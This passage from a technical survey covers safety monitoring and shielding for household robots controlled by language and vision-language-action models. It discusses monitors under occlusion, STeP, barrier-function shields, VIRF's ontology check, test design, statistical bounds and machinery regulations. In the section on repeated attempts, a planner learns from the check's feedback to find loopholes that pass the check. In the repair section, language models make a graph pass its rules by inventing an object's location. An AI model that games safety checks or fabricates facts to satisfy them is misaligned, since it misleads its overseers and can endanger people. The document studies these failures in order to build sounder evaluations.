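Suppose someone walks behind the open fridge door and the camera loses track of them. If the software deletes them from the list of people and leaves it empty, the monitor may report that the rule holds, since a statement about every person is true when the list is empty. The robot would then pass the safety check because it can't see the person. This is the closed-world assumption again, and here a mistake could injure someone.

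Bollig's definition of a verdict avoids this. The monitor reports "true" only if the rule holds in every course of events that fits the observations, "false" only if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise. With the person behind the fridge door, some of those possibilities are safe and others aren't, so the verdict is "?".

An explicit assumption can delay that uncertainty. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) reports that stated assumptions allow earlier verdicts, even on rules about events that the monitor can't observe. For example, the monitor might assume that nobody in the house moves faster than 1.5 m/s. If the person was 1.4 m away when they disappeared and the robot is standing still, they can't be within 0.5 m for another 0.6 s. The monitor can report that the rule holds until then, and "unknown" afterwards.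 The verdict can be wrong if the assumption is false, for instance if a child runs faster than 1.5 m/s.

If a robot approaching a blind crossing reacts only to what it has detected, a hidden person may appear when no available command can prevent a collision. The method in *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that someone may be anywhere in the hidden area and expands that area at the highest speed at which the person could move. It then simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and permits a command only if the manoeuvre would still avoid the expanding area.

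A kitchen robot carrying a knife at 1 m/s needs 0.7 s to stop. Someone walking out of a doorway at 1.5 m/s covers 1.05 m in that time. Adding the robot's 0.45 m stopping distance and a 0.5 m safety margin, the robot must stay 2 m from the doorway. At half the speed, it needs about 1.34 m. In a small kitchen, the only practical choice may be to slow down before every doorway. *UniManip* (2026) applies similar caution to objects on a table by treating space the camera can't see, such as the area under a basket's rim, as probably occupied.

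Watching for longer doesn't always help. Bollig gives an example of a system in which an error leaves no visible trace, so faulty and normal runs look identical forever. A robot with only a camera has the same problem with the enamelled steel bowl that looks ceramic. Its monitor would report "unknown" until another sensor or a person identified the material.

### From an instruction to a monitored rule: STeP

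Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, built a system that writes STL rules from an ordinary instruction and uses them throughout the task. It works like this:

1. GPT-5.4 receives the instruction, a camera image and a log of recent events, and writes one STL formula for the whole task. It can use only conditions from a fixed library, such as "grasped" and "placed".
2. The formula contains constraints that apply throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, and goals with time windows. A program splits it into one subtask per goal and attaches all the lasting constraints to each subtask.
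3. A motion planner finds a path for the current subtask. A controller then adjusts the movement ten times a second, looking 1.6 s ahead and favouring movements with a higher robustness score.
4. A monitor calculates the score as the robot moves. If a safety condition falls below its threshold, or a goal's time window closes before the robot reaches the goal, the system asks GPT-5.4 for a new plan. The request includes recent images, robot positions and scores.

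The researchers tested STeP on 49 simulated combinations of a task and a constraint. The constraints were spatial (such as keeping out of an area), logical (such as doing things in a certain order) or temporal (such as waiting). They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of STeP in which GPT-5.4 wrote a cost function for the controller to minimise instead of an STL formula. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the task without breaking a constraint.

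| Constraint | Combinations | STeP | Cost instead of STL | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 23 | 74 | 17 | 22 |
| Logic | 8 | 100 | 67 | 25 |
| Time | 11 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Several kinds | 7 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 49 | 80 | 20 | 14 |

The version with a cost is the fairer comparison because it shares STeP's language model and general structure. It broke a constraint in 55% of runs, compared with 20% for STeP. SmolVLA broke one in 53% of runs according to the paper's results table, but 66% according to its introduction. In simulation, STeP had the exact position of every object, which a physical robot would have to estimate.

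On a physical UR3e arm, STeP had to estimate those positions with a depth camera. The tasks involved staying out of certain areas, sorting, sharing a workspace and handling fragile objects. STeP completed tasks safely more often than the version with a cost in all four categories. The largest gain, 45 percentage points, was for fragile objects.

The log of scores helped in a separate test, in which a simulated robot had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. When the time window closed, the log showed that the drawer had stopped at the same point throughout, so GPT-5.4 could infer that the robot had to remove the bottle. With up to three new plans per trial, STeP succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the log.

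STeP still broke a constraint in a fifth of the simulated runs, so its constraints aren't hard. This may be partly because its controller adds the robustness score to other aims, such as following the planned path smoothly, and can trade one against another. The SHACL navigation system had the same weakness when it only penalized forbidden routes. STeP's controller also predicts the robot's movement 1.6 s ahead but assumes that everything else stays where the camera last detected it. Someone walking at 1 m/s would move 1.6 m in that time.

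### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield is a program between the model and the motors that changes any command that would break a rule. For continuous movements, researchers often build one from a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For the knife rule, h can be the margin from before, d − 0.5. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

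ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under the command, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The shield calculates the command closest to the model's own that meets this condition, so it leaves safe commands alone.

With α = 2 per second and a person standing still, the condition limits how fast the robot may approach:

| Distance | Margin h | Highest approach speed |
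|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

The guarantee follows from the last row. When the margin reaches zero, the condition allows only commands that maintain or increase it, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe, whatever the model proposes.

The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the shield's equations predict. To follow the speed limits in the table, a robot travelling at speed v has to brake at α × v. With α = 2 and a speed of 1 m/s, it has to brake at 2 m/s², which is the hardest the robot in the earlier example can brake and leaves no margin for its 0.2 s delay. With α = 10, the same robot could stay at full speed until 0.6 m but would then have to brake five times harder than it can.

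The proof also assumes the shield has the person's correct position and speed. If someone 0.7 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the condition requires the robot to back away at at least 0.6 m/s. A shield that treats the person as stationary would let the robot approach at 0.4 m/s.

#### Tests on vision-language-action models

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier shield on a physical Franka arm controlled by one of two VLAs, π0.5 or GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. Each figure is the percentage of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

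| Training and shield | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no shield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary demonstrations, shield | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths, shield | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Paths around obstacles, shield | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

Without the shield, the arm collided in every run, although its training included the same kinds of obstacle beside the path. With the shield it never collided, but a model with ordinary training usually failed the task because the shield pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, where the model's commands were unreliable. Training on demonstrations that followed several paths largely solved this, even when those demonstrations contained no obstacles to avoid.

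Better training alone did not reliably prevent collisions. With the shield off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

A shield that brakes the arm along its planned path keeps it in familiar positions, but can't get it past an obstacle that blocks the path. VLAs produce commands in series, so *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) suggests adjusting a whole series together. In its example, this takes the arm around a bottle and on to the goal.

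Agarwal's results are less reassuring. The shield covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard with a camera. In simulation, it reduced the share of episodes with a disturbed hazard from 65.62% to 27.27%. The test was strict, counting any displacement over one millimetre as a disturbance, but the arm still touched the hazard in 13.17% of episodes. When a person moved the hazard by hand near a small physical arm, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it.

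These failures don't contradict the proof, because the system doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, as Agarwal acknowledges. The shield estimates the hazard's shape and position from images, predicts the forearm's movement only approximately, and doesn't cover the elbow and upper arm. In a test with the estimate frozen at the start, moving the hazard by just 50 mm left the shield with 27.6% of its benefit. Perception errors explain only part of the problem. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest, 22.44% of episodes had a disturbance when the shield used camera estimates, and 18.43% did when it used the hazard's exact shape and motion.

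Sometimes no command meets the barrier condition, for instance when a person is approaching faster than the robot can retreat. Agarwal's program then carries out the model's original command, so it gives no protection in the most dangerous situations. The standard filter that *LIBERO-Safety* describes has a slack variable, which lets the program break the condition with a penalty, so it always produces an answer but the constraint becomes soft. Of these three designs, only Kim and colleagues' method treats the constraint as hard, because it permits a command only if the backup manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. Even then, the constraint is hard only for people who move no faster than the assumed limit.

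### Fast rules and slower reasoning

Reasoning over an ontology is too slow to stop a moving arm. The table combines Agarwal's measurements, made on a laptop, with the time VIRF's reasoner takes to check one step of a plan. The last column shows how far a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel in that time.

| Task | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the barrier condition | 2 ms | 2 mm |
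| Update the hazard's position | 3 ms | 3 mm |
| Get the next commands from the VLA | 177 ms | 18 cm |
| Find the hazard in the camera images | 458 ms | 46 cm |
| Decide which object is the hazard | 1.15 s | 1.15 m |
| Check one step against an OWL rule base | 1–2 s | 1–2 m |

The first two tasks can run while the robot moves. The others must finish before the robot needs their results.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) divides the work this way for a mobile robot. A vision-language model looks at the scene and writes constraints such as "avoid the area around the wet floor sign". Other software marks that area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of it. The method relies on the robot recognising a dangerous area before entering it, so the slow steps must finish before the robot gets there.

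An ontology could replace the vision-language model for dangers that someone can specify in advance. Before the robot picks up a bread knife, the reasoner would infer that the knife is a sharp utensil and that sharp utensils must stay 0.5 m from people. It would pass that distance to the monitor, which would then need to check only how far away the nearest person is and whether the gripper is closed on the knife. If the robot is holding something the reasoner hasn't classified, the monitor can apply the strictest limit until the reasoner classifies it.

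The fast rule should depend on as few labels as possible. In six of 624 episodes in one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the shield protected the wrong object. A monitor that applies the 0.5 m rule only to things labelled "person" could similarly miss a crawling child. It would be safer to apply the rule to anything within range that isn't on the robot's map of the room. The robot would then also stop for a moved chair, which is annoying but easy to fix.

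After the robot stops, there is time to run the reasoner to explain the stop. The monitor's record contains the time, the rule and the margin, and the reasoner can add why the rule applied. The user would read that the robot stopped because it was carrying a bread knife, which is sharp, and someone was approaching.

### Choosing a response

Once a monitor flags a possible violation, the robot can stop, retreat, ask or replan. These responses differ mainly in how long they take and in what must be true of the surroundings for them to work.

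| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The danger comes from the robot's own movement | The person keeps approaching, or the robot stops in a bad position |
| Retreat | Someone is approaching and the space behind the robot is clear | The robot hits something it can't see |
| Ask | A fact is missing and the robot is already in a safe position | The person is the one in danger and has no time to answer |
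| Replan | The goal is still possible in another way | The new plan relies on the same wrong scene description |

Asking and replanning take seconds, so the robot has to stop or retreat first and stay safe while it waits. It should also update its scene description before it replans. If a grasp has failed and the software still lists the glass as held, the new plan will start from that error.

Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while pouring from a kettle will keep pouring boiling water. One that stops with a pan of oil on a lit burner may start a fire, and one that stops in a doorway may block somebody's way out. If a robot's arm has trapped a hand against the worktop, holding still keeps the hand trapped. The word "stop" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the arm holds its position or that it loses power and drops what it is carrying.

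The right response therefore depends on what the robot is doing, and the robot can't work it out in the 0.2 s it has to react. A designer could store a response for each kind of action in the rule base, for example "tilt the kettle upright, then hold still" for pouring and "turn off the burner, then move back" for frying. Before each action, the reasoner would send the monitor the matching response along with the distance limit. The plan checker can try the response on its copy of the scene at each stage of the action, just as it tries the plan. If the robot can't stop the action safely at some stage, such as when lifting a heavy pot with nowhere to put it down, it should clear a space before it starts.

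## Measuring how often the check is wrong

A check can accept a violation (a false pass) or block an acceptable plan (a false rejection). A test has to count both, because a check that blocks every plan has no false passes but is useless. VIRF, for example, failed to reject 12.1% of unsafe tasks and rejected 20.2% of safe ones.

Comparing published figures requires checking their definitions first, because the same error can have opposite names. Wu and colleagues call an accepted unsafe task a "false positive", while engineers who build detectors usually call it a "false negative" because the detector missed a violation.

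### A test procedure

A useful test needs four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Example in the kitchen | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Put the clean glasses on the shelf | Accept a sound plan |
| Planted violation | Heat soup in a steel bowl in the microwave | Reject |
| Impossible task | Fetch a cup when there isn't one | Reject every plan |
| Acceptable but unusual task | Heat tea in a ceramic mug in the microwave | Accept a sound plan |

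The ordinary tasks show how often the planner produces bad plans. They will probably contain too few violations to measure the false-pass rate, so the tester also deliberately adds some. The unusual tasks reveal rules that are too broad, such as VIRF's rule against mugs in microwaves.

The procedure is then:

1. Collect tasks that people really give the robot, leaving out any that the authors of the rules used as examples.
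2. Plant several violations of every rule, and add the impossible and unusual tasks.
3. Have the planner write plans for the tasks, and save them.
4. Ask two people to judge each plan against the real kitchen, without seeing the check's verdict.
5. Run the check on the saved plans with a scene description that a person has corrected.
6. Run it again on the same plans with the description from the robot's own perception.
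7. Count false passes, false rejections and "unknown" verdicts separately for each rule.

The plans have to stay the same in steps 5 and 6. A planner also reads the scene description, so it might write a different plan for each version, and the tester couldn't tell what had changed the verdict. With the plans fixed, the two runs separate the causes of error:

| Verdict with corrected description | Verdict with robot's own description | Likely cause |
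|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error |
| Wrong | Wrong | A rule, the reasoner or the code around it |
| Right | Wrong | Perception |
| Wrong | Right | Two errors that cancel out |

The case in the last row can occur when the rule against mugs would wrongly block a ceramic mug, but the camera software labels the mug as a bowl, so the plan passes. Fixing the camera software would then make the check look worse.

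Wu and colleagues ran VIRF's main test only with corrected descriptions and measured perception separately. This isolates the reasoning but doesn't give the error rate of a robot that relies on its own camera. After the two runs, a team should therefore also test the whole system live, with the planner and the check both using the robot's own description.

Counting false passes separately for each rule matters because an overall rate can hide a rule whose violations the check always misses. If a tester plants ten violations of each of 50 rules, and the check misses only the ten violations of one rule, the overall false-pass rate is just 2%.

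### Planting violations automatically

Breaking every rule by hand takes a long time and is easy to do unevenly. Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Repair with Large Language Models*, automated this for SHACL. They start with a graph that obeys every shape. For each condition in the shapes, a program works out an edit that breaks it, called a violation-inducing operation, and applies the edit to a fresh copy of the graph. In a kitchen, the edits would look like this:

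| Condition | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every target has at least one location | Delete the location of glass_1 |
| A gripper holds at most one object | Add a second object to the gripper |
| Every target belongs to the class Object | Delete the class of glass_1 |

Some conditions take more than one edit to break. Suppose a rule requires at least one clean glass on the table, and the table has two. If m objects meet the condition and the rule requires at least n, the program must disqualify m − n + 1 of them, which here is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. It can disqualify each glass by marking it dirty or by taking it off the table, so there are 2² = 4 ways to break the rule. The program chooses among such options at random until it has covered every condition.

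One operation can produce several validation results. In the researchers' graphs of building equipment, the average was 3.2 and the maximum was 13. A tester should therefore count planted violations rather than validation results, or a few heavily connected objects will dominate the score.

*A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems*, a later paper by the same group (Lin, Fierro and colleagues), proves that the method produces an edit for every condition it can reach and break. The method can't reach some conditions because of the starting graph. For example, if a rule requires every drink to be in a cup or a glass, and every drink in the starting scene is in a glass, the program never tests the part about cups. A team can reduce this problem by using several starting scenes that satisfy different parts of each rule.

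Each test case contains only one planted violation, which makes a failure easy to trace. But these tests can't show whether one violation hides another, as a contradiction in OWL can.

A SHACL validator should find nearly all of these violations because the program derives them from the same shapes, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the rules are correct. The planted violations are more useful for testing the rest of the system, such as whether an OWL version of a rule gives the same result and whether the robot stops when the result is "unsafe". To test perception, someone has to plant the violation in the room by putting a steel bowl in the microwave, with the power disconnected, instead of editing the bowl's material in a file.

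#### Repairs that satisfy the rule

Lin and colleagues built the method to test how well language models repair broken graphs. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, up to 348 broken graphs with nine kinds of prompt. On average:

- 97% of the repairs had valid syntax.
- 86% removed the violation.
- 50% restored the original graph.

The gap between the last two figures matters for robots. If the tester deletes the location of glass_1, a model can satisfy the shape by stating that the glass is on the table when it is on the shelf. The repaired description passes the check, but the robot reaches for the glass in the wrong place.

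The 50% figure doesn't mean that the other half of the repairs were bad. In the later paper's example, a conference's reviewing starts before submissions close, and the organisers could fix this by moving either date. But a robot's scene description records facts rather than choices, and the glass is in only one place. Models newer than those tested in January 2025 would probably score higher, but no model can work out an unrecorded location from the rules alone. The robot should look for the glass instead of asking a model to guess where it is.

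A logic program had the same problem. On the building graphs, it removed the violation in 97% of cases, but its chosen repair restored the original in only 33%. The best combination of language model and prompt removed the violation in 92% of cases and restored the original in 68%. The logic program looked for the smallest edit, and the researchers' encoding of the task prevented it from reconnecting some existing objects. A third system, a neural network trained on past edits to Wikidata, mostly returned empty repairs. It still scored 100% for valid syntax, because an empty repair has no syntax errors.

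### Edge-case scenes from language models

Planted violations test known rules in scenes that somebody has already chosen. Language models can help with the choice of scenes by proposing unusual ones. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, did this for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles:

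1. One language model reads a description of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes scenes as lists of positions and sizes.
2. A second model criticises each scene, and the first revises it.
3. An ordinary program checks the format.
4. The robot attempts each scene 50 times in simulation.
5. If the robot fails at least five times, has more than 24 collisions or visits too few tiles, the program asks for similar scenes. Otherwise it asks for something different.

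The robot failed more often in 512 of these model-written scenes than in two sets of 512 random ones. One of the hardest scenes had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 attempts. Each scene has a written description, so an engineer can group the failures and see that clusters near the start are a general weakness.

The random scenes covered more of the possible layouts than the model's scenes, which usually had the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, with obstacles tending to lie along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. A team should also keep the two sets of results apart and take a realistic error rate only from the ordinary sample, since a search for failures will find them more often than a household would encounter them.

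The generated scenes need checking too. The instructions allowed at most ten obstacles, but some scenes had more, even after the second model's review. Hodge and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit in code instead of lengthening the prompt. Some revised scenes were also easy, although the program had prompted for variations on a difficult scene.

A model writing kitchen test scenes might put a fridge inside a glass, or label a scene "metal in the microwave" when the steel bowl is on the counter. The first scene is impossible, and the second would be counted as a false pass when the check correctly accepts it. A simulator can reject impossible layouts, and a person can confirm the labels. The check being tested shouldn't do this filtering, because it could remove the scenes it gets wrong.

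### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the robot completes 100 test plans without a violation. If the true chance of a violation is p per plan and the plans are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A violation rate of 3% is still compatible with the result. For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. The last column shows how many violations a day the bound would allow in a service that runs 500 plans daily.

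| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.15 |

The real rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. The team would need about 550,000 trials with no violations to bring the bound down to one violation a year.

If all 1,000 trials are planted violations, the 0.3% applies only to bad plans. A service that produces 50 bad plans a day would then have at most 0.15 false passes a day, not 1.5.

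VIRF produced no hazardous plans in 210 tasks, which puts the upper bound on its rate of hazardous plans at about 1.4% if the tasks were independent. They shared 28 kitchens and many of the same hazards, so the true bound is probably higher. In an extreme case, 100 trials with no failures might consist of ten near-copies of each of ten scenes. If the copies always gave the same result, the test would effectively have ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

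### How many accepted plans are bad

The false-pass rate is the share of bad plans that pass the check. Users care more about the share of passed plans that are bad, which also depends on how often the planner produces bad plans.

Take 1,000 plans, of which 10% are bad. With error rates close to VIRF's, 12% of the bad plans pass and the check rejects 20% of the good ones:

- Of the 100 bad plans, 12 pass.
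- Of the 900 good plans, 720 pass.
- The share of accepted plans that are bad is 12 ÷ 732, or about 1.6%.

The check reduced the share of bad plans from 10% to 1.6%. But it rejected 180 good plans and 88 bad ones, so about two thirds of its rejections were wrong. The table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse planner.

| Plans that are bad | Accepted plans that are bad | Rejected plans that are good |
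|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 96% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 67% |
| 50% | 13% | 19% |

With the best of these planners, nearly every rejection is a false alarm, although the check hasn't changed. People who see so many false alarms will want to override the check, and they may do so when it is right. Reducing false rejections therefore becomes more important for safety, as well as convenience, as planners improve. A team also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the planner, even if the rules stay the same.

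### Repeated attempts

Systems such as VIRF ask for another plan after a rejection. This helps when a good plan exists, but if none does, every new attempt is another chance for a bad plan to pass. If each attempt passes 12% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.47

With ten attempts, the chance that the check wrongly approves at least one plan is 72%. A robot in a kitchen without a cup could therefore get approval for a plan that needs a cup just by trying repeatedly.

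Attempts at the same task are rarely independent. If the planner keeps returning the same plan, a deterministic check keeps giving the same verdict. The 12% may then be tasks on which the check is always wrong, in which case five attempts are no riskier than one. When attempts are only partly alike, the risk will usually lie between 12% and the 47% expected for five independent attempts.

A planner that learns from the check's feedback can fall outside that range. Suppose the check reports that metal in a running microwave is dangerous. The planner might move the soup to a glass bowl, which is the purpose of the feedback. But it might also choose a container with no recorded material, which would pass VIRF's procedure as printed. If the chance of passing rose from 12% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% over five attempts, the chance of an approved bad plan would be

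1 − 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.85

Feedback can also lead the planner to give up. Full VIRF accepted fewer unsafe tasks than the version without explanations, so explanations don't seem to have helped Gemini find loopholes. VIRF's error rates are for whole tasks, including any retries, so the formula for five attempts doesn't apply to them. A planner trained for a long time against the same check would have more chances to learn the check's gaps, so a team should test that planner on violations that weren't in its training.

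A tester should measure the whole loop and report the result per task, with a fixed limit on attempts.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Every planted violation starts from a written rule, so a check with no rule about animals in microwaves can still score 100%.

A benchmark can omit the same hazards as the rules it is used to test. SafeAgentBench barely covers the food-safety and chemical hazards in Wu and colleagues' drafted rules. Its simulator can't represent bacteria spreading from raw meat to a salad, so its scores couldn't reveal a missing rule about that. Wu and colleagues built new scenes with such hazards, and VIRF identified dangers that a planner without it missed. But they designed the scenes around the rules they already had, so a hazard missing from the rules could also be missing from the scenes, and the test wouldn't expose it.

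Finding a missing rule requires evidence from outside the rule base. One source is a simulator that records harm directly, as Hodge and colleagues' did with collisions. Accident reports are another. People who haven't read the rules can also review accepted plans and independently list hazards.

Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together the teams listed 46, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

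Hodge and colleagues apply ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, to their robot. The standard distinguishes known unsafe situations from unknown ones. A search can find unknown unsafe situations, but it can't show how many remain. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage.

### What standards and law ask of a safety function

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, changed in 2025. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the old version set one reliability requirement for nearly all safety-related control functions, while the new one lists the functions separately and gives each a default level. The levels are either performance levels (PL), which run from a to e, or safety integrity levels (SIL), a parallel scale.

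| Safety function | What it has to do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose another level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

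KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives one option as SIL 2 with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a limit of about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 770 years of failure-free operation, so engineers calculate it from component failure rates and the ways the system detects faults.

This figure covers equipment failures, not a working vision model mistaking steel for ceramic, so it can't be compared directly with a false-pass rate. The difference in scale is still informative, since even 1.5 violations a day is one every 16 hours.

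The standard wouldn't apply to the kitchen robot anyway. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 excludes service robots and consumer products for household use. The standard still usefully indicates what safety engineers expect when a robot can injure someone.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so a home robot might be exempt while the same robot in a restaurant kitchen would not be.

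Under the Regulation, a safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Blocking metal in a microwave would fit that definition if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people. Several requirements would then matter for an ontology-based check:

- The manufacturer has to assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must remove hazards by design where possible before it relies on protective measures.
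- Users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable.
- Faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and errors in its logic, must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- The system has to keep a record of safety software versions for five years. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also keep data on software-based safety decisions for one year.

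Wu and colleagues suggest that a future VIRF could update its rule base from experience. The rule about changes would restrict such updates, which would need safeguards against a new rule that permits something dangerous.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" also require third-party assessment. It isn't obvious whether this includes a vision model that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025) argues that most machine-learning components will probably count, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells certification services, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

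An EU law published in July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. The European Commission still has to write these more detailed rules, and Taylor Wessing expects them by August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

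#### Could an ontology-based check qualify?

The reasoner on its own might qualify for use in an industrial safety function. It is ordinary software that gives the same verdict for the same input, so engineers can test it and trace its errors. But a safety function includes everything from the sensor to the motor, and here that includes a model's scene description. VIRF's perception scored 76.3% on object labels, so the complete check falls far short of the reliability that industrial safety functions need.

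Duplicating the system, a common way to handle faults, wouldn't help much either, because both copies of the vision model would label the enamelled steel bowl as ceramic.

These requirements don't rule out such a check as an extra layer. A simpler safety function would then have to prevent injury when the check is wrong, using as few interpreted facts as possible. For example, a scanner can slow the arm whenever anything comes close, without recognising a person, and a metal sensor can block the microwave's power without recognising a bowl. The ontology-based check would still be useful for catching bad plans earlier and explaining them.

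### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- For each rule, its source, a violation that the check caught and a similar harmless case that it accepted.
- The number of trials, false passes, false rejections and "unknown" verdicts for each rule, with upper bounds wherever the count is zero.
- Results for the same plans with a corrected scene description and with the robot's own.
- Results per task for the whole loop, including impossible tasks and all retries.
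- The names of the people who labelled the plans, what they could see, and how often they disagreed.
- Hazards found by people who hadn't read the rules, and what the team did about each one.
- The versions of the planner, perception software and rule base that the team tested, and which changes require a new test.
- The separate safety function that protects people when the check passes a bad plan, with its performance level and the calculation behind it.
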